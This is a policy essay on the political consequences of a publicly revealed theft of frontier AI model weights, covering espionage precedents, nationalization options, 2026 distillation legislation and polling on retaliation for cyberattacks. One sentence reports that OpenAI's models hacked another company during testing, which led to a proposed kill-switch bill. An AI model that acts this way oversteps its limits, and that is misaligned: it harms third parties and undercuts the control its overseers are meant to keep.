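In 1995 American analysts began to suspect that China had obtained design information about the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, and the FBI investigated in secret. In February 1998 President Clinton signed a directive ordering the department to build a stronger counterintelligence program. So knowledge kept inside the government led to tighter control, but slowly and only within the president's existing powers.

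The New York Times reported the suspected theft on March 6, 1999. Two days later, the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos whom the FBI had been investigating for years. In May a House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox published a declassified version of the Cox Report, which said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on US ballistic missiles. A more cautious intelligence assessment, released a month earlier, found that spying had probably sped up China's work on future weapons but hadn't led to any apparent modernization of China's deployed forces.

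In October Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency within the Energy Department, to run the weapons program. Congress also restricted foreign visitors to the laboratories and required polygraph tests for many employees.

| Measure | When | What the spy scandal added |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence directive | February 1998 | Nothing, since the case was still secret |
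| Stricter licensing of satellite exports | October 1998 | Nothing; an earlier controversy over satellite launches in China led to it |
| Lee's dismissal | March 1999 | Probably speed |
| New nuclear security agency | October 1999 | Votes for an older idea |
| Polygraphs and limits on visitors | From 1999 | Probably most of the political support |

The new agency shows why it's hard to separate what a scandal causes from what it merely allows. In June 1999 a presidential advisory panel led by the former senator Warren Rudman recommended a more independent nuclear agency. The panel described decades of warnings about security and management that the Energy Department had failed to act on. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy windows" for moments when advocates can attach the solutions they have ready to whatever problem is getting attention. Without the scandal, Congress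 might have left the department alone for years. But the scandal didn't produce the plan, so the plan's merits and faults can't be attributed to it.

Those faults turned out to be serious. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos for weeks. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Tennessee plant that stores the country's highly enriched uranium. In 2014, a panel appointed to review the agency for Congress concluded that the experiment in partial independence had failed. A government that reorganizes AI development after a theft shouldn't assume the new organization will keep secrets better.

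The scandal also created pressure to find a culprit. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but never with spying, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for the government's treatment of him. An internal Justice Department review found that investigators had settled on him far too early. Lee had, however, copied secret weapons files onto tapes, which investigators discovered only after the case became public. They never established who, if anyone, gave China the W-88 information.

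### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. No single revelation prompted it, and it relied on existing criminal law, so it wasn't securitization in the full sense. It better illustrates what happens when a government spends years telling the public that a rival is stealing its technology.

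MIT Technology Review compiled 77 of the Justice Department's China Initiative cases in December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned research integrity, and most of these accused academics of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, partly because many of the others were in China and out of reach. Nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

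Some of the cases were serious. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of those, 72 percent didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Publication records showed that departures of such scientists rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. That figure overstates the initiative's effect, because departures had been rising since 2010, and the pandemic and better jobs in China also led people to leave.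 The survey may also have attracted the most worried scientists. Even so, fear was clearly common beyond the few people who faced charges.

For AI, the most damaging domestic effect of an announced theft could be the loss of researchers from China. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. If many of them left, the victim's research would slow and its rival's might speed up. The United States made this mistake in the 1950s with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech. It took away his security clearance in 1950 and five years later let him leave for China, where he led the missile program.

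A company that discovers a theft will screen its staff more closely whether or not the public knows, but publicity would add pressure on universities, other laboratories and prosecutors. A plan already exists, since the House voted in September 2024 to revive the China Initiative under another name.

### From security standards to public ownership

"Nationalization" is often used loosely for any government involvement in AI. The table separates five forms of state control.

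| Form of control | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Sets rules for protecting weights, as advice or as a condition of contracts | Federal guidelines for AI security |
| Vetted staff | Requires background checks or limits access by citizenship | The June 2026 order on Mythos |
| Compulsory orders | Tells a company what to produce, withhold or shut down | The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put government orders first |
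| A single national project | Combines the companies' frontier work under government direction | The Manhattan Project |
| Public ownership | Takes some or all of a company's shares | A federal stake in AI companies |

These forms don't always go together. In a national project, the government could direct private contractors without owning them, as it did with DuPont during the Manhattan Project. It could also own half of a company and let the managers run it. Ownership alone doesn't improve security, so a theft is a good argument for the first two forms but a rather weak one for ownership.

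The forms of state control also differ in how much they depend on publicity. A president can write security terms into contracts and issue some compulsory orders without publicly explaining why. Buying half the industry, or funding a national project big enough to replace it, would require money from Congress, and members would need a reason they could give their voters.

### One national project or several companies

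In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that private startups couldn't protect superintelligence from foreign spies and shouldn't be in charge of it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The commission's aim was to beat China, and its case didn't depend on a theft of weights.

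Supporters of nationalization can argue that a single project would end the race among American companies, which would no longer have to cut safety tests to release a model first. It could also put all the security staff and money in one place. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, gives these arguments weight but tentatively opposes centralizing, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The paper leaves open whether a single project would improve security or reduce racing overall, since a large government effort might also alarm China and become a more tempting target.

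The model by Armstrong and colleagues helps show when having fewer domestic competitors would matter. Each follower limits the leader's safety to the follower's distance behind divided by its enmity, meaning how much it would mind losing to the leader, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose a second American company is 0.08 behind and has an enmity of 0.4, because it wouldn't much mind losing to a compatriot. A foreign state has an enmity of 0.8, and a theft cuts its distance behind from 0.6 to 0.2. The second company limits safety to 0.2 with or without the theft. Removing that company would raise the limit to 0.75 without the theft, but only to 0.25 with it.

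| Situation | Limit set by the second company | Limit set by the foreign state | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, before the theft | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| One project, before the theft | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Separate companies, after the theft | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One project, after the theft | None | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Merging the companies raises safety by 0.55 before the theft but by only 0.05 afterwards, because the foreign state is then close enough to keep the leader rushing. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values, because a merger removes only the domestic limit and a theft tightens the foreign one. A theft would therefore strengthen the political case for a national project while weakening the argument that such a project would slow the race.

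Safety could then rise or fall. If the project frightened the rival enough to raise its enmity to 1, safety would fall back to 0.20, erasing the merger's benefit. If the rival merged its own developers too and closed the gap to 0.1, safety would fall to 0.125, lower than with separate companies. But if better security helped the project rebuild its lead to 0.4, safety would rise to 0.50. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether a government project could keep its models from being stolen again.

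The US government's record of protecting secrets isn't encouraging. Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos even though it was under military guard. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. A year later, an unknown group began publishing hacking tools that seem to have come from the National Security Agency. The state has resources that companies lack, including counterintelligence agents and legal power to vet staff, but it would also gather the most valuable models in one place, where a single spy might reach all of them.

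Classification would also make it harder for rivals to see each other's progress soon enough, which Fudenberg and Koh's model of rivals who pace themselves requires for restraint at intermediate hazards. Fewer outsiders would be able to object if the project neglected safety. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has already removed most of its officials' names from its website. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency, there was a real risk of AI being misused.

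China could respond quickly to a visible American project. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet bomb program under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, head of the NKVD, the Soviet security ministry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AI would be easy to spot and could provoke sabotage. A government that announced the project as its answer to a theft would at least give Beijing an explanation for it other than a bid for domination, though Chinese officials might not believe it.

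Adam Thierer objects to state control on broader grounds. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management, for stated reasons ranging from security to jobs. That history suggests that many people who cited a theft as a reason for state control would have wanted it anyway, though it doesn't show that all such calls are wrong.

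### What Washington did in 2026

The accusations that Chinese firms had distilled American models are a partial test of how politics would react to a publicly revealed theft of weights. Distillation is much less serious than stealing weights, so it should provoke a weaker reaction. But officials and journalists often called it theft, and the accusations were public, repeated and aimed at a rival state's companies.

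The clearest response was the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. The bill aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed American models (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). According to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), it would order an assessment of such attacks and create a public list of attackers, whom the government could then subject to export restrictions and sanctions. Huizenga called these attacks "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*).

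The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Such unanimity is unusual, but the bill required little of anyone in the United States, since it targets foreign firms and gives the government no control over American ones. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost about $35 million through 2031. The bill had still not become law by November 15, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged the federal government to pass it.

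Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, also used the issue to promote older aims. The day after the vote, he welcomed a White House announcement about Chinese AI theft and promised to keep working on export controls (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*). His bill had passed committee in a package with two others, one to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and one to reward people who report chip smuggling (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*).

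In July the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Kimi K3 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window. But the debate was mostly about how to restrict China. In October a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed the mildest form of state control, federal guidance to help companies resist distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

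The November rule on remote access to chips went further, but its stated aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries, not to respond to theft (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centers outside China. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China.

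The idea also predated most of the year's accusations. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House had passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials could share a draft of the rule with industry as soon as September. If a scandal affected the timing, it was probably the one over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive the week before the administration issued the rule. The distillation accusations may have added to hostility toward Chinese AI firms, but there is no good evidence that they caused the rule.

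The same rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that control in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and the Trump administration announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the framework. An export control wouldn't physically stop a thief, but a government that had come to see stolen models as a threat to national survival would hardly have repealed its only export control specific to weights.

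Trump announced his "AI Force" on September 19. He compared it to the Space Force, the military branch that Congress created during his first term, and said it would look out for the "bad" aspects of AI. ABC News reported that the force's role was unclear and that a new military branch would need action from Congress. Trump didn't give theft as a reason for the force.

*Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (Klippenstein, 2026) includes some early reactions to the force. Representative Rich McCormick said that China was moving fast and America needed to move faster. Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company, wanted the force to fund work on AI for cyberdefense and biodefense under strict clearances. But someone from the tech industry feared that the administration would use the Pentagon to dominate AI rather than letting civilian agencies regulate it. Announcing a theft would help all the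 supporters make their cases, and McCormick's remark suggests some of them would use it to argue for speed rather than security.

The year's main proposal for compulsory powers also did not result from theft. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked another company during testing, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The hack may have been more alarming than stolen weights because the AI itself did the damage.

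Senator Bernie Sanders came closest to proposing nationalization in June, when he called for the public to own half of the big AI companies. Hale (2026), in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*, reported that Sanders wanted the companies to contribute to a sovereign wealth fund. By "stolen" he seems to have meant taken from the American public, not taken by a foreign state. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that the plan would give the government both control over the companies and a reason to keep them from ever failing. A government that profited from AI companies could also be slower to order a pause.

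Republicans had also shown some interest in federal stakes, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked as hypocrisy. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that the country couldn't leave it to oligarchs.

| Measure or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Was theft the stated reason? |
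|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved in committee, not yet law | Yes, by distillation |
| Bill for guidance on distillation | Proposed in October | Yes, by distillation |
| Rule on remote access to chips | In force | No, evasion of chip controls |
| AI Force | Announced, duties unclear | No, the "bad" aspects of AI |
| "Kill switch" bill | Proposed in July | No, a hacking incident during tests |
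| Sanders's 50 percent stake | Proposed in June | No, sharing AI's gains with the public |

The administration itself preferred to work with the companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised that approach over regulation while presenting an industry accord in September. A theft of weights would test this preference much harder than distillation did, because the obvious defense is better company security, and the theft would show that company security had failed. Even then, the government would have less drastic options than taking the companies over. On the day it learned of the theft, before the public was told, it could require the victim to tighten security to keep its federal contracts.

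## Public pressure for retaliation

After announcing a theft, a government may face demands to punish the thief. Surveys and past hacks suggest that when a theft destroys nothing, public anger does little to make leaders respond more harshly than they would have in private. People who worry about this pressure usually expect voters' anger to make restraint politically damaging. Most Americans do want some response to foreign hacking, but they tend to prefer sanctions to attacks, and presidents have sometimes done less than impose sanctions without obvious political damage. Officials and legislators are more likely than voters to push for a dangerous response, and some of them would do so even if the theft stayed secret.

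### Attention and anger

People can't get angry about a theft they haven't noticed. In December 2020, investigators revealed that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter American agencies and businesses. *SolarWinds Hack*, by Smeltz and Helm, found that about seven weeks later, 61 percent of 1,021 adults surveyed had heard or read at least a fair amount about the hacking, but only 18 percent had heard or read a great deal. Attacks that disrupt daily life get more attention. In May 2021, a week after a cyberattack stopped the Colonial Pipeline from carrying fuel to the East Coast, 85 percent of Americans knew about it.

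That figure comes from Leffel's *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response*, which also cites a 2017 survey on what people feared most from cyberattacks. In that survey, 43 percent named damage to infrastructure, 34 percent the theft of personal information, and only 22 percent the theft of classified government information. AI is far more prominent now than it was in 2017, so the theft of a model might worry people more than the theft of government secrets did then, although the stolen secret would still not be their own.

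Theft can make people angry, though. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Four groups watched realistic television news reports about either a train derailment that killed seven passengers or the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each report blamed either a cyberattack or a conventional attack. A fifth group saw no report.

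Each report made the people who saw it angrier than those who saw none, and anger explained a substantial part of their support for retaliation. The report of cyber theft produced the least support for missile or cyber strikes, about 0.4 points lower on a six-point scale than the report of a deadly conventional attack. A deadly cyberattack produced as much support as a deadly conventional one. These differences came mainly from the British and Israeli participants; Americans' support varied little between reports. The cyber theft report also described terrorists stealing ordinary people's money, which is easier to resent than a foreign government copying a company's model weights.

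People who saw no report wanted retaliation about as much as those who read about a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people showed that respondents who saw no report had imagined an attack with many casualties. Announcing only that a hostile state had "attacked" an AI company might therefore cause more anger than explaining what the state stole.

### Deaths matter more than losses

*Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps and Das, 2017) provides the clearest evidence on what makes people want military force. Kreps and Das recruited 2,000 people online and described a Russian cyberattack to each. In some versions, the hackers stole $3 billion or $30 billion from bank accounts. In others, they caused nuclear plants to melt down, killing hundreds or thousands of people. They also varied whether Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved and whether Democrats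 and Republicans agreed that it was.

| What changed in the story | Effect on support for air strikes |
|---|---|
| The attack killed Americans | Up about 32 percentage points |
| Both parties agreed that Russia was involved | Up about 6 points |
| The attack was larger | Up almost 4 points, just short of statistical significance |
| Russia was "almost certainly" involved | No appreciable effect |

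Deaths had no effect on support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack against Russia, but party agreement raised support for both by about 6 points. The 32-point figure probably overstates the effect of deaths alone, because a nuclear meltdown is frightening in other ways. The size of the loss had only a small effect, even though the larger bank theft was ten times as costly. Voters might therefore not be much keener to retaliate if a company valued its stolen model at $30 billion instead of $3 billion.

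*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) describes a conjoint experiment in which Americans judged invented cyberattacks that differed in several features at once. They supported retaliation in kind, but were willing to go further as economic damage and deaths increased. They also wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. Support for harsher retaliation could therefore be higher if a state stole weights, but the theft would not at first cause the economic damage or deaths that also increased it.

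Stealing Chinese models in return would also make little sense. The United States has little use for stolen copies, and Chinese developers already give many of their best models away.

Public pressure to retaliate could depend as much on how the thief takes the weights as on their value. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports a December 2020 poll that asked people about a "physical, in-person attack" in which Russian-sponsored agents stole large amounts of personal information. More than two thirds preferred an offensive response, far more than after the SolarWinds hack. The method of theft may not explain the whole gap, because the word "attack" may have suggested violence and the two thefts involved different information. Still, people might be angrier at a spy who carried the weights out of an American laboratory on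 a drive than at a hacker in Shanghai who took the same file.

### Certainty and timing

Researchers disagree about whether damage matters. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied the method, damage, timing and certainty of attribution of a hypothetical attack. They found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the damage. Covertness had the largest effect, with people less willing to retaliate when the government discovered an attack late or was unsure who had carried it out. This was true of physical attacks as well as cyberattacks, which may help explain why other researchers find the public less concerned about hacking.

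*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) also found that people were less willing to retaliate when attribution was less certain. The study asked 2,025 Americans to choose between scenarios. In a typical question, there was a 70 percent chance that China was responsible for one attack and a 40 percent chance that Britain was responsible for the other (Georgia Tech, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, 2024). How much certainty mattered depended on who the suspect was and on the respondent's political party.

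Kreps and Das found no such effect, but their respondents may not have seen as much difference between "probably" and "almost certainly" as they would have between two percentages.

These results suggest that the public would react mildly to many thefts of weights. Copying a file causes no physical damage, so a company might not discover the theft for months, and investigators might trace it only to a group with loose ties to a state. If a government waited until it was sure before naming the thief, the delay could cool the public's anger.

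But people don't always wait for officials to name a culprit. *Can you have it both ways* argues that people whose country has been attacked tend to feel angry, and that anger makes them confident about whom to blame even when the evidence is weak. The supporting experiment described a terrorist attack, so the effect may be weaker for theft. Even so, after the accusations of 2026, many Americans would suspect China as soon as they heard that someone had stolen a leading model.

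### What people want their government to do

Two polls by the Chicago Council, a research organization, show how much the answers depend on the question. The Council asked about SolarWinds in January 2021 and about cyberattacks in general in July 2021.

| Response | Support after SolarWinds, by party | Support after cyberattacks in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | At least 70% | 85% |
| Cyberattacks on government computers | 46% of Republicans, 48% of Democrats | 59% |
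| Cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure | 25% or less | 35% |
| Air strikes on military targets | 12% or less | 41% |

Support for air strikes was more than three times as high in the general poll as in the SolarWinds poll. The general poll came two months after the pipeline attack and didn't name Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Some respondents may also have pictured a deadly attack, as in the experiment by Shandler and colleagues. The SolarWinds figures are the better guide to how the public would react to a theft of weights, because the Russians were also after information in that attack.

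The National Interest polled about 2,500 Americans in December 2020 and asked which response to the SolarWinds hack they most preferred. It reported that 42 percent chose an offensive response, meaning a cyberattack or a physical attack. Over 57 percent chose something milder, with 42 percent preferring sanctions, 9 percent a public denunciation, and 6 percent no response. But according to the same article, 59 percent of men and 40 percent of women favored an offensive response. Those figures can average 42 percent only if about nine in ten respondents were women, so the public may have been more evenly split than the 42 percent figure suggests.

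In Smeltz and Helm's poll, people who had followed the story most closely were somewhat more aggressive. Sixty percent of them favored cyberattacks on Russian government computers, though only 13 percent favored air strikes. More news coverage might therefore increase support for hacking back, but it's also possible that people who already take a hard line on Russia read more about Russian hacking.

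### Whether restraint costs a leader anything

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers at home by backing down after a public threat. In the best-known version of the idea, published in 1994, James Fearon argued that the risk of this damage makes threats more believable, because the other side knows the leader can't easily retreat. A government can announce that a state has stolen a model without making a threat. A president who promises "severe consequences" is much easier to accuse of weakness than one who says investigators are still at work.

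The surveys above measure what people want, which doesn't reliably predict how they vote. Someone who would prefer a cyberattack on Russia may still vote to reelect a president who chooses sanctions, and may have forgotten the episode by election day. None of the polls show that voters punished a leader for restraint after a theft.

Leaders can also satisfy an angry public without doing anything very dangerous. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (Shandler, 2026) argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis. They can answer a demand for action with a cyber operation, which sounds tough but stops short of open war.

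Governments have shown restraint after provocations before, although those provocations were physical. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and attacks that overloaded Turkish websites, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). In June 2019 the United States responded to Iran's downing of an American drone with a limited cyber operation, not air strikes. Since leaders held back in these cases, they should also be able to hold back after a theft of AI weights.

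### Five public hacks of American targets

The record of real hacks fits the polls fairly well. The times below run from when a hack became public to when the US government officially blamed someone.

| Hack | What the hackers did | Time to official blame | Demands at home | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Wiped computers and leaked files | 25 days | Stand up to censorship; some called it an act of war | Sanctions on North Korea |
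| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Copied records on more than 21 million people | No formal accusation under Obama | Better security and the director's resignation | No public penalty for China |
| Presidential election, 2016 | Stole and published Democrats' emails | About 16 weeks | Divided, partly by party | Sanctions on Russia; 35 diplomats expelled |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Spied on agencies and companies | About 3 weeks for a tentative statement, 4 months for a formal one | Politicians of both parties wanted retaliation | Sanctions on Russia; 10 diplomats expelled |
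| Salt Typhoon, 2024 onward | Spied on phone networks | About a month | Legislators wanted tougher action and more secure networks | Sanctions on one Chinese company; broader ones shelved |

The Sony hack was the only one of the five cases in which hackers destroyed a lot of data, and the one that led to a firm accusation fastest. President Obama promised a proportional response, but he called the attack cyber-vandalism and disagreed with Senator John McCain, who called it an act of war. The response was also quick because the United States had almost no trade with North Korea to lose. North Korea's internet connections failed for several hours in December 2014, but Washington never confirmed any involvement.

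The breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal government's employee records, is the closest match to a theft of weights, because the hackers copied very valuable files and broke nothing. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He also expressed some admiration for the operation and said that American spies would have done the same if they could. Congress and federal workers directed much of their anger at the agency, and its director resigned a day after it announced the full scale of the loss. An AI company that lost its weights could expect similar treatment.

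The election hack shows that domestic pressure can force a tougher response over a president's resistance. Kreps and Das recount that Obama, McCain and Senator Lindsey Graham called for aggressive measures against Russia, while President-elect Trump questioned its role and thought retaliation inappropriate. In July 2017 the Senate voted 98 to 2 for a bill that tightened sanctions and limited Trump's power to lift them. Trump signed it but called it flawed. However, the Russians had published hacked emails to influence an election, so politicians had a personal reason to care, which they might not have if a model were stolen.

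Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies, is the best recent test of whether publicity compels retaliation. The hackers reportedly broke into the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance (Axios, *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, 2025). The Biden administration sanctioned one Chinese company in its last days. Mike Waltz, Trump's incoming national security adviser, had said that the United States should go on the offensive and punish the hackers more severely.

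Trump's administration planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, and contractors that allegedly worked for it, according to Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency*. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had halted the plan. They wanted to avoid derailing a trade truce, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). American agencies had joined allies in August 2025 in naming three Chinese companies that they said had helped the hackers behind the campaign, so Axios slightly overstated the case when it wrote that the administration had made no public response.

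The restraint then spread to other measures. In February 2026, Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* described a pause in several technology restrictions before a planned summit with Xi Jinping. The shelved measures included a ban on China Telecom's American operations, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Specialists, former officials and legislators criticized this restraint, but there was no broad public revolt, even though the hacking had been public for more than a year.

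The government has also acted against Chinese hackers in less visible ways. In August 2026 it disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices to attack key industries and federal agencies for years (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Taking away hackers' tools is a fairly safe way to retaliate, but it wouldn't recover a stolen model.

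In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions over stolen AI secrets on five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Before the sanctions, a judge threw out the espionage counts, let the trade secret counts stand and gave Ding a one-year prison term. Prosecutors are appealing to have the espionage counts restored. China promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response to the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

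The sanctions came more than two years after prosecutors made the case public. If voters' anger had driven the sanctions, they would probably have come much sooner.

The five cases show that publicity alone doesn't force a president to respond harshly. Relations with the accused state seem to matter more. Matt Pearl, a specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that earlier administrations had also commonly toned down criticism of China during economic negotiations. Five cases can't show what the government would have done if the same hacks had stayed secret, however, and the table leaves out any covert retaliation.

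### Voters and elites

Some of the strongest demands for retaliation have come from politicians, officials and military officers. After SolarWinds, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of an "invasion" and President-elect Biden promised to impose substantial costs on those responsible, while the public leaned toward milder options. The effect of party agreement in Kreps and Das's experiment suggests that these elites can also shape what voters want. Democrats and Republicans already agree about Chinese theft of AI more than they do on most issues, so a president who accused China would probably benefit from party agreement from the start.

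Military training may also make people more willing to use force. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) cites research showing that cadets are more hawkish than civilians. The paper surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who read about an attack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Depending on the version they read, the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and used either cyber or armed means.

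After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Escalating meant responding to a cyberattack with physical force, or striking the state behind a group of insurgents. The gap is partly due to the options offered, because cadets who read about an armed attack by Iran's army could not choose a response more severe than the attack. The researchers therefore compared the answers with the results expected from random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent escalated, compared with 43 percent expected at random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent did, compared with 29 percent at random.

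A third of the cadets chose to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which is worrying, but the attack in the scenario had killed soldiers. Most cadets were also cautious about whom they would strike. When Iran's own army attacked, 27 percent favored a physical strike on Iran, compared with 7 percent when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran. Using a private contractor to steal weights might protect a state in a similar way, even if everyone knew whom the contractor worked for.

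When the cadets explained their choices, they wrote mostly about proportion, deterrence and the danger of a wider war. Few mentioned what the public or other countries would think. Cadets don't face elections, so their explanations are weak evidence of how a president would reason. But they suggest that some of the people who plan and carry out military operations would favor retaliation for reasons unrelated to publicity.

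The case for elite influence has limits. Politicians may call for retaliation because they expect voters to like it, and Kreps and Das note that leaders may follow public opinion when experts disagree about what to do. Public opinion also seems to limit how far politicians can go. Few Americans would support bombing a country over stolen information, but most would support sanctions, so politicians have wide discretion over responses between the two.

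Publicity would therefore matter mainly by bringing more elites into the decision. All 535 members of Congress could demand action, and a veto-proof majority could impose sanctions the president didn't want. Congress is much less able to make a president order a cyberattack or a military strike, so its pressure is more likely to lead to economic retaliation.

### Why stolen weights could be different

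A frontier model may have more military value than the records and emails taken in earlier hacks, because a thief could use it to find software flaws or attack networks repeatedly. But lasting value alone hasn't led to harsh retaliation before. Stolen background checks on millions of federal workers stay useful to spies for decades. From 2008 to 2014, a Chinese businessman named Su Bin helped hackers steal data on American military aircraft, including fighter jets, and the publicly known response was to prosecute him. The main difference between weights and aircraft data is that a thief can use weights sooner, without having to build anything, so officials might feel that they already faced a working weapon.

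Officials might also believe they have only a short time to act. The victim could hope to disrupt the model's use before the thief has it running widely. Later, the thief may have trained other models with it and spread copies across the country.

Suppose a stolen model gives the thief the same benefit every month for eight months, until newer models make it obsolete. A response that came after 25 days, the time it took to blame North Korea for the Sony hack, could prevent up to 90 percent of that benefit. A response that came after four months, when the government formally blamed Russia for SolarWinds, could prevent at most half. Officials who thought this way wouldn't wait for hearings and opinion polls, so voters would have even less influence than usual.

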